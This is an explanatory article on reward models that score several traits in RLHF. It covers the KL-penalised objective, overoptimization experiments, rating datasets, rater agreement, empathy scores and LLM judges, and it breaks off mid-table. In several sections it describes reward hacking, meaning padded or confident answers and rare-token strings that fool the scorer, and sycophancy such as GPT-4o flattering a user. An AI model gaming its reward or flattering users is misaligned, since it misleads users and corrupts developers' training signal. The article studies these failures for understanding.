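# Reward models that score several traits: training on ratings, weighing the traits, and the risks

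## What it means to score an answer on several traits

A chat assistant begins as a language model that learns to continue text. It then learns to follow instructions from example answers, and after that it usually learns from judgements of its own answers. People cannot judge every answer this last stage requires, so developers train a reward model to score answers to prompts, then train another model to produce answers that score higher. Most reward models return one number, but some return several trait scores, one for each named trait of the answer, such as correctness, length or kindness. Someone has to decide which traits to score and how much each should count.

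### The training loop

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) describes the standard loop. The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the training program draws prompts from a set, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score applies to the whole answer, not each word, and an answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

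The policy enters this loop already competent, while the reward model is only a rough stand-in for what people want. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting point. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The whole objective fits on a line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

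Here x is a prompt from the set D, y is an answer from the policy π, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the model before this stage. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have written. The developer sets β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from π_ref.

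This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers begin equally likely and one scores a point higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up about seven times as likely as the other if β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. The multiplication is the same when the extra point is a mistake by the reward model, which is the main reason the method is delicate.

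Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model, and it requires no training of the policy. The policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting model, by a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand, and each further doubling of n adds only about 0.7. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning on one axis. It finds that reinforcement learning diverges far more for the same progress, so a safe limit on divergence for one method is no guide to a safe limit for the other.

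### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the scorer, without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Lambert's examples include padded, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and strings of rare tokens that happen to score highly. Detecting it requires comparing the proxy score, which training pushes up, with a gold score from a more trusted judge that is not used in training.

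Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve R = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b.

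Random noise explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, picking high scorers selects for lucky noise as well as good answers. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold score should therefore still rise slowly, but in the experiments it fell. Either the noise was of a more harmful kind, or the optimiser had found regions where the proxy was systematically wrong.

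The KL penalty did little to prevent this in Gao and colleagues' runs. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

How early to stop depends on how much the proxy has learned. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the candidate answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence budget K can then gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward, however good its information. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m draws beats the average by only about σ√(2 log m). The smaller of these two limits applies, so the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons,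 and doubling it requires roughly squaring the dataset. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, the paper's formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Both experiments used a single score learned from pairwise choices, with a larger model in place of people, so their numbers should not be applied to human ratings of separate traits. The mechanism probably still applies, because each trait score is also a learned proxy, and a policy trained on several of them has several sets of errors to exploit.

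### One verdict or several scores

Suppose a user writes that he has lost his rent money at roulette and feels sick. He adds that black has come up eight times in a row, so red must be due. A model could reply kindly that it is sorry, that anyone would feel the same, and that his luck is bound to turn. It could also reply correctly that the spins are independent, that the chance of red is still a little under one half, and that he has misunderstood probability.

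Usually, a rater sees the two answers and picks one. If she picks the kind one, the record shows only that the first answer beat the second. It doesn't include her reason, so a reward model trained on thousands of such records has to infer which features made the winners better. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, make this their main criticism of pairwise data, because a model can learn to reward an accidental feature, typically length. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, adds that a choice alone doesn't show whether the losing answer was terrible or nearly as good as the winner. He also notes that most reward models still learn from such choices.

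With trait scores, the rater, or the model trained to imitate her, instead gives each answer a separate score for each trait. To use hypothetical scores on a scale from 0 to 4, the kind answer might get 4 for supportiveness and 0 for correctness, while the correct answer gets 1 for supportiveness and 4 for correctness. These scores record the disagreement between the two traits, but the training loop above accepts only one number per answer, which is commonly a weighted sum of the trait scores. With equal weights, the correct answer wins by 5 to 4. If the weight on supportiveness is doubled, the kind answer wins by 8 to 6, and the policy learns to tell gamblers that their luck will turn.

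A third answer could say that losing the rent is frightening and that nearly everybody feels a colour must be due after a long run, but that no colour is due and he should stop for tonight. This answer scores 4 on both traits and wins under any positive weights. The two traits are therefore compatible in principle, though they conflict among the answers that the policy produces. If the policy never samples an answer like the third, the weights determine which fault it learns.

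Unlike a model trained on ratings, a model trained only on choices between answers to the same prompt learns nothing about the absolute level of its scores, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, the successor dataset. One could add ten points to every answer about roulette and none to answers about tax without changing any of those comparisons. A correctness rating of 4 is at least supposed to mean the same thing for both prompts, which matters to a developer who wants to set a minimum score.

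### Quality attributes and character traits

Supportiveness and correctness are different kinds of trait. Correctness, coherence and verbosity are quality attributes, which describe an answer's content or form, while kindness and warmth are character traits, which describe its manner towards the user. A rater can check quality attributes, with effort, against the facts and the text, but judgments of character traits depend on how the answer comes across, which varies from reader to reader.

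An answer's manner can also vary while its content stays nearly the same. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of main points, and then advises rest. A scorer that measured only correctness would give the two replies similar scores because their advice is much the same. The gambler's case is harder because the easy way to be kind to him is to agree with him.

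A well-known failure of this second type occurred in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, affirming whatever users believed or wanted to hear. It praised a user for claiming to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident relative to being accurate. That is a plausible explanation for the GPT-4o episode, though he does not show that it was the cause.

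Research on numerical ratings mostly does not deal with kindness. Wang and colleagues listed the attributes that raters had scored in three open general-purpose datasets. Their own HelpSteer had scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, Open Assistant had scores for quality, creativity and humor, and HH-RLHF had only pairwise choices. The best evidence on warmth comes from fine-tuning on answers rewritten to sound warmer and from rewards built on users' reactions. A finding about correctness scores may not hold for supportiveness scores.

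### Forerunners

Google used separate ratings for its LaMDA family of dialogue models before ChatGPT was released. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how five crowdworkers judged each response for sensibleness (whether it made sense in context), specificity (whether it belonged to that conversation in particular) and interestingness. A response earned a mark for a trait when at least three of the five answered yes. It had to be sensible to count as specific, and specific to count as interesting.

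Thoppilan and colleagues had a good reason for wanting more than one measure. A trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 per cent on sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models of the time, but it scores poorly on specificity. They also valued separate metrics for debugging, since they could, for example, look up the responses with low safety scores and work on those.

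LaMDA learned to predict the crowdworkers' marks, so the same model wrote and scored the candidates. The system threw out any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and returned the top one. This would now be called best-of-n with a weighted sum of trait scores and a minimum level for safety. The team justified the weight of three only by saying that it worked well across the metrics. They also used the predicted scores to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000 for further fine-tuning. They did not run reinforcement learning against the scores, so LaMDA shows that such scores can select good answers but provides less evidence about what happens when a model is optimized harder against them.

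A year later, the volunteer project Open Assistant collected ratings on a larger scale. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from over 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers rated quality, creativity, humor, helpfulness, rudeness and violence on five-point scales, so the scores included a few traits of manner. In a separate task, they ranked alternative replies to the same message. A small number of very active volunteers supplied a large share of the data, which matters more when rating humor than when checking spelling.

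Wang and colleagues created HelpSteer after training on the Open Assistant ratings and finding factual errors, incoherence, long-windedness, and weak results on tasks such as summarising and extracting information. In the volunteers' data, creativity correlated only modestly with quality (0.34), and humor slightly negatively (−0.10). They concluded that such traits are not essential to helpfulness and can detract from it, so they chose five attributes closer to the content. That seems right for business documents, but the correlations pool every sort of prompt, and humor that spoils a summary may be what a user wants elsewhere. The choice helps explain why the public record on numerical ratings is mostly about quality attributes.

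### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories now routinely combine several sources of reward, although the developers of the leading models do not publish their full recipes. According to Lambert's summary of DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model R1, the final stage of training mixed automatically checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. For some newer models, developers train a specialist model for each subject area and then distil the specialists into one. Kimi K3 draws on nine specialists and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. Dividing the training by skill does not settle how to score the manner of an answer within each skill.

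The laboratories' most visible documents about character are statements of intent. OpenAI shared its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution that sets out the traits and values it wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, has said that Anthropic uses the constitution as a guide in supervised learning, which trains the model on example answers. Lambert thinks other stages probably use it too. He calls how hard any developer works to make its models follow such a document "a major unknown". It is also unknown whether a trait named in such a document ever becomes a number in a reward.

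## Choosing the traits and collecting the ratings

To turn a trait into a number, someone has to name it, describe each point on a scale, find people or models to do the rating, and decide which ratings to keep. HelpSteer2 documents these steps unusually well, because Wang and colleagues published the raters' full instructions and reported agreement figures for three stages of the work.

### Naming the traits and wording the scale

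HelpSteer2 uses the same five attributes as the first HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues chose correctness and coherence because they reasoned that users need both before they can trust an answer on any task. They added complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had linked longer answers to higher human preference. The fifth attribute, helpfulness, is an overall rating. An answer can hardly be too correct or too coherent, but complexity and verbosity describe style and have no best value.

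Raters scored each attribute from 0 to 4, with a written description for every point. For complexity, 0 meant that a child could follow the answer, and 4 meant that an expert in the field could have written it. They judged verbosity relative to the prompt, so two answers of equal length could get different scores. In one worked example from the instructions, a user asks whether a paragraph about a band contains religious comments, yes or no. The bare answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while the same answer as a full sentence gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Both get 4 for correctness. In another example, an answer that blames eczema on a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is easy to follow.

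The scale for correctness is less clear-cut and measures completeness as well as accuracy. An answer with a small omission can score 3, but one with a small invented fact scores 2. A score of 4 requires the answer to carry out the whole task, and an answer to the wrong question gets 0 even if everything in it is true. Many people would call answering the wrong question a failure of helpfulness, so the definitions of the two attributes overlap.

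### Who rates, and how many

For the first HelpSteer, about 200 contractors in the United States passed an English test, took a training course and then rated 35 sample answers as an exam. Each answer received ratings from one contractor, who did not compare it to the others. Wang and colleagues preferred this to comparisons because it scales better, since four answers need four ratings but six pairwise comparisons.

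HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for each answer. If the helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per answer. Each rater scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, because early trials suggested that this made the scores better calibrated. It also makes the scores partly comparative, since a 3 for helpfulness may reflect how good the other answer was.

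The raters' skills limited which prompts could be used. Over 95 per cent of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues removed those that needed programming or another language, because the raters could not judge the answers. They also acknowledge that the data may be less useful outside the United States because all the raters were American. This seems a small problem for ratings of correctness but a larger one for ratings of kindness, because manners differ between countries.

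The benefit of extra raters follows from a standard formula. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, the average of m raters has reliability

$$R_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Reliability here is the expected correlation between that average and the average of m other raters from the same pool. In the first round of HelpSteer2, agreement between raters was 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. If we treat these figures as r, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.38 for coherence.

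### Reading the agreement figures

Those agreement figures are weighted kappas. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce if each rater kept the same habits, such as giving many high scores, but matched scores to answers at random:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O is the number of answers to which the first rater gave i and the second gave j, and E is the number expected by chance. Squaring the gap makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

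Suppose two raters score 20 answers from 0 to 2. The table gives the observed counts, with the chance counts in brackets.

| | Second rater: 0 | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: 0** | 3 (1.25) | 2 (2.5) | 0 (1.25) |
| **First rater: 1** | 2 (2.5) | 7 (5) | 1 (2.5) |
| **First rater: 2** | 0 (1.25) | 1 (2.5) | 4 (1.25) |

The raters differ by one point on six answers and never by two, so the top of the fraction is 6. By chance, they would differ by one point on 10 answers and by two points on 2.5, which makes the bottom 10 + 4 × 2.5 = 20. Kappa is 1 − 6/20, or 0.70.

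Now suppose that nearly all the answers are good. Both raters give 13 answers a 2 and one answer a 1, and they differ by a point on the other six. They again agree exactly on 14 of the 20 answers. But two raters who give so many 2s would often agree by chance, so the bottom of the fraction shrinks to 6.4 and kappa falls to 0.06. A low kappa can therefore mean careless raters, a vague trait, or answers that hardly differ.

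The HelpSteer2 figures need reading with this in mind. The last column gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Kappa, first round | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, after final filter | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 |
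| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 |

Raters were not unusually far apart on coherence, although it looks like the trait on which they failed. The published standard deviations imply that two raters typically differed by about 0.7 points on coherence and 0.8 on helpfulness. This estimate is rough because the published figures may describe scores already averaged over raters, but correcting for that would only make the two gaps about equal. Most of the answers came from models that rarely wrote incoherently, so raters had few differences in coherence to detect, and a reward model can learn little from their coherence ratings.

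### What the cleaning removed

Some of the rise in kappa came from better instructions, in which Wang and colleagues settled edge cases such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. They and their contractor, Scale AI, also dropped raters who often disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest ratings where there were five. Finally, they removed every prompt on which the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than two points, which eliminated about 10 per cent of the samples. Over the whole project, they discarded about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

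Keeping the three closest scores out of five raises kappa even if everyone rates at random. The final filter used only the helpfulness scores, and it raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791 but barely changed the kappa for complexity. So 0.791 measures agreement among the ratings that were kept, and a new rater would probably agree with them less.

Whether the lost ratings were noise depends on the trait. A rater who disagrees with the others about a fact may have missed an error or may be the only one who caught it, while a disagreement about manner may involve no mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the individual HelpSteer2 annotations and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24 per cent of pairs, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. Wang and colleagues knew that some disagreement reflects taste, and chose the two-point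 limit partly to allow for it. On a supportiveness scale, the same limit could remove answers that comfort one reader and irritate another, which a developer may want to know about.

### Five columns, fewer signals

Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943 in HelpSteer2, so either one accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in the other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a paper on panels of LLM judges, treats k votes with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. By the same formula, the helpfulness and correctness ratings together are equivalent to 1.03 independent ratings.

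The first HelpSteer has a similar problem. Correctness alone explains 72.7 per cent of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525), and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues present the 73.0 per cent as support for their choice of attributes. Complexity and verbosity still describe something about an answer, but it has little to do with how helpful people find it. HelpSteer2 might fairly be said to measure one strong signal shared by helpfulness and correctness, a weak one for coherence, and one or two for style.

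One explanation for the overlap is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences the ratings of its separate traits. A rater who likes the reply that told the gambler his luck would turn may judge its arithmetic too leniently. The other explanation is that helpfulness depends on correctness, because wrong answers rarely help. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. The correlation rose from 0.85 in the first dataset to 0.94 in the second, and they suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, their helpfulness depends on whether the facts are right. The overlapping definitions would also raise the correlation.

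Given the raters' agreement, a kappa of 0.79, the formula for averaging puts the reliability of three raters at about 0.92. If helpfulness and correctness were the same trait under two names, and a rater's errors on one were unrelated to errors on the other, the two averages would correlate at about 0.92. The published correlation is slightly higher, so the errors are probably related, and a rater who overrates an answer's correctness tends to overrate its helpfulness too. A halo effect would cause this, but so would a conscientious rater who misses a false claim and then, believing the answer, marks it as helpful.

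The simplest way to test the two readings is to have different people rate each trait, with one group checking facts against sources and another rating helpfulness. If the correlation fell by more than rater noise can explain, part of it came from individual raters' impressions. But a confident tone might impress both groups, so a second test should alter the answers themselves. It could first add one false date to an otherwise unchanged answer. If helpfulness depends on correctness, both scores should fall and coherence should stay the same. The test could then change only the tone of the original answer, and a change in the correctness score would be a halo effect.

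*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) comes close to the tone test. The researchers had models write more or less assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with those of experts. The crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and missed more of their factual errors. However, asking for less assertive answers changed content as well as tone, raising the rate of wrongful refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. The experts' separate count of errors partly makes up for this, and the result is good evidence that tone can distort ratings of correctness.

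A more precise way to change one trait at a time is to have a language model rewrite the answer. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o find the words in an answer that bear on one attribute, then rewrite the answer based on those words. They did this for 15 attributes, including correctness, coherence and sensitivity, to see which changes alter a reward model's preference. Human raters could score the same rewrites, but someone would first have to check, for example, that a rewrite meant to change sensitivity hadn't also changed the facts.

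### Making warmth and empathy rateable

Social psychologists commonly treat warmth and competence as the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. People seem warm when others infer that they are well-meaning, friendly and sociable. By extension, an answer is warm to the degree that it leads users to make the same inferences.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) describe empathy in conversation as acknowledging someone's emotions, experiences and perspective, and responding sensitively, so that the person feels understood. They found no universally accepted way to measure it and compared four sets of questions. One question is whether a response expresses warmth, compassion or concern. Another is how far the responder gave emotional support, such as reassurance, and this is an adequate definition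 of supportiveness. None of the questions mentions kindness by name, so a developer who wants a kindness score has to write and test a question for it.

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes its traits from the Empathy Cycle, a psychological theory that Godfrey Barrett-Lennard set out in 1981. In this cycle, one person understands another's feelings and expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in. PERM gives each step a score. On the supporter's side, *resonation* measures whether the model has recognised the user's emotion, its cause and the need behind it, and *expression* measures whether the reply conveys this fittingly and naturally. On the seeker's side, *reception* measures whether the reply would leave the user feeling understood and supported.

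The model writes an analysis of the user's situation, then the reply. An LLM judge uses five-point scales to score the analysis for resonation and the reply for the other two traits. The training reward combines these three scores through a harmonic mean. Another score, from a bystander's standpoint, penalises rambling, repetition and flattery.

The division is attractive because it scores understanding a person separately from sounding understanding. In one of the paper's examples, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. A stock reply can share her happiness at length without acknowledging that she may be exhausted. Wang and colleagues tested each score's contribution by retraining the model with one score left out at a time. They used EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence that relies on LLM judges. The full method reached 66.6 out of 100 overall. Dropping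 resonation, the understanding score, cut that to 62.3, while dropping expression left it at 66.2. On the benchmark's 20-point warmth scale, removing expression lowered the result by 0.6 points and removing reception lowered it by a full point, although PERM's designers meant expression to capture warmth. Resonation clearly adds something, but the evidence that expression and reception are separate traits is weaker, since small differences like these could change in another training run.

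### How well raters agree on empathy

To measure agreement, Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer 21 questions about empathy in 200 conversations where one person had a problem and another offered support. The weighted kappa between two experts was typically 0.58, compared with 0.47 for correctness in the first round of HelpSteer2. Both figures were calculated before any selective discarding. The comparison is loose because the raters, scales and texts differ, but it is evidence against the idea that traits of manner, such as empathy, are too subjective to rate.

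A selection of the questions shows how much the wording matters. The first column of figures gives the range across the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare the median expert score with the crowd's and the LLM's.

| What the question asks about the response | Expert pairs | Experts and crowd | Experts and LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.74–0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
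| How much emotional support does it give? | 0.59–0.74 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Would it make the person feel validated? | 0.59–0.69 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | 0.39–0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Does it express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.35–0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person? | 0.26–0.62 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| How far does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

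Experts agree most when they can see evidence of the trait in the reply, such as a question or a piece of advice, and least when they have to guess what the responder understood. A developer who wants a score for kindness could therefore ask raters about visible features of a kind reply.

Many of these traits also overlap. One set of nine questions covers whether the person would feel understood, validated, accepted, seen and so on. For eight of the nine, ratings on the other eight explain over 90 per cent of the variance. The experts were applying one general judgement to nearly all the questions, much as the HelpSteer2 raters did with helpfulness and correctness.

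### Annotators, users and LLM judges

Paid annotators without special training rate responses more generously than experts do. The crowdworkers in Kumar and colleagues' study gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and the typical agreement between the two groups was only 0.33. In one of the four datasets, the experts marked some responses as dismissive, and in 48 per cent of those conversations at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. One such response was a remark that we all wish things were different. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers reward good intentions. Averaging the ratings of more crowdworkers does not close the gap, because they tend to be lenient in the same way. The exception is the question about warmth, where agreement with the experts reached 0.70. Untrained people may therefore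 be adequate judges of whether an answer sounds warm, but much poorer judges of whether it supports anyone.

Only users can report how a response made them feel. For six questions, Kumar and colleagues could compare outside ratings with those of the people who had sought support. Agreement with the seekers was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. If warmth depends on how an answer comes across, this result counts against relying on experts to rate it. The researchers caution that seekers and crowdworkers may both inflate their scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree without any shared insight. Users also tend to like answers that flatter them, so their ratings can't substitute for a measure of good support.

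LLM judges are cheap enough to score every answer during training. The best-known early example is UltraFeedback, a dataset Cui and colleagues released in 2023, in which GPT-4 rated answers on aspects such as truthfulness and following instructions. Wang and colleagues decided against using GPT-4 ratings for HelpSteer, objecting that nobody understood GPT-4's biases as a rater well enough, that people had not checked the ratings afterwards, and that OpenAI's terms barred using its output to build competing models.

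The method spread anyway, and its usual form is now an LLM judge with a written rubric. On empathy, the typical agreement between the LLM and the experts was 0.60, about the same as between two experts. This comparison slightly favors the LLM, because it was compared with the median of three experts, which is more stable than any one expert's rating. The LLM's lowest agreement, 0.17, was on whether a response dismisses the person's feelings, a fault that a supportiveness score should catch.

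A judge can score the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses the second method for its main results, to avoid halo effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested this method on student essays, measuring halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's sub-scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. When models and two trained people scored the same essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the human rater with the higher halo. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, however, because the estimates depend on how halo is calculated.

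The larger problem he found was that judges differed in severity. Twelve judges gave 977 Brazilian practice essays marks out of 1,000, and their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. On a set of English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, against about 1 per cent for two trained people. Judges also differ in severity when they score empathy. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended PERM by having the judge write new criteria for each user. Two judges then gave the same untrained model 3.73 and 2.86 out of 5. After training, their scores rose by similar amounts, 0.80 and 0.72 points. Comparisons between models can therefore stay valid after a change of judge that would make a fixed pass mark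 invalid.

A judge's score for the same answer also varies from one call to the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and one rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score. Judges also often gave better and worse answers the same score. Averaging repeated ratings makes the score more stable, but Sunkavalli found that it does not reduce a judge's bias. Adding different judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models labelled 1,000 items with known answers, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

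An LLM judge's severity can also change from one model version to the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider and found a shift in severity every time, including one of 133 points between versions of Claude Sonnet. A developer who updated the judge halfway through a project would see a false drop in quality. Sunkavalli recommends keeping a fixed set of human-scored answers, running the judge on them regularly, and correcting for the difference. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. With 100 essays, correcting each judge's average reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human raters about which essays were good.

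## Training the scorer on ratings, on comparisons, or on both

Developers train a scorer on raters' judgements so that it can predict how raters would judge answers they haven't seen. They can use almost the same network for ratings and comparisons. The main difference is the loss, a number that measures how badly the scorer's outputs fit the raters' judgements. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

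### Predicting the ratings

Rating regression starts from an existing language model, which reads the prompt and the answer up to a special token that marks the answer's end. The final layer turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which the model would normally use to predict the next token. Each list can draw only on the text up to its own token, so the list for the end token, h, is the one that can reflect the whole answer. The developer replaces the part that predicts tokens with a linear layer, which has its own weights w and constant b for each trait k:

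$$s_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$$

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used five of these outputs, one per attribute, and trained the network to reduce the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}}=\sum_{k}(s_k-a_k)^2$$

Here a is the raters' score for the trait. Suppose an answer's ratings are 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, and the scorer predicts 2.5, 3.2, 3.8, 1.5 and 2.4. The loss is the sum of the squared differences, 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.74. Training changes the linear layer and the language model beneath it to reduce this loss.

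Squared error favours traits whose ratings vary a lot. A scorer that always predicted the average for each attribute would have a loss equal to the sum of the attributes' variances. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness make up 68 per cent of that sum, and coherence makes up 9 per cent. Better predictions of the first two can therefore reduce the loss much more than better predictions of coherence. A developer who cares about a trait whose ratings vary little may need to rescale them.

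The other side effect is that the best prediction is always an average. If half of readers would rate a reply 4 for kindness and the other half would find it patronising and rate it 0, the best prediction is 2, the same score as for a reply that everyone finds mediocre.

### Learning from comparisons

Bradley-Terry training uses the same network with a single output, r. It takes its name from a statistical model of 1952, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses the first answer:

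$$P(y_c \succ y_r)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this loss as the most common objective for reward models, and says comparisons are popular because they are simple and fit naturally with such probability models.

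Raters can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a companion to HelpSteer2, let m be 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They compared the regular loss with two others that use this number. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap. The scaled loss, their own proposal, multiplies the whole loss by m. With Δ for the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, the three are:

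$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

### One pair through each loss

Suppose raters score two of the replies to the gambler who lost his rent. For helpfulness, they give a 4 to the reply that comforts him and corrects his belief about roulette, and a 1 to the reply that promises his luck will turn. They also judge the first reply much better, so m is 3. The scorer currently gives the replies 3 and 2, so their order is right but the gap is too small.

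The squared error is (3 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The scorer's two scores differ by 1, so the regular Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313, the margin loss is 2.127 and the scaled loss is 0.940. If the scorer had given the replies 13 and 12 instead, all three Bradley-Terry losses would stay the same, but the squared error would rise to 202.

The table shows what happens at other gaps when raters judged the chosen answer much better. A negative gap means the scorer wrongly gave the other answer a higher score.

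| Gap between the scores | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
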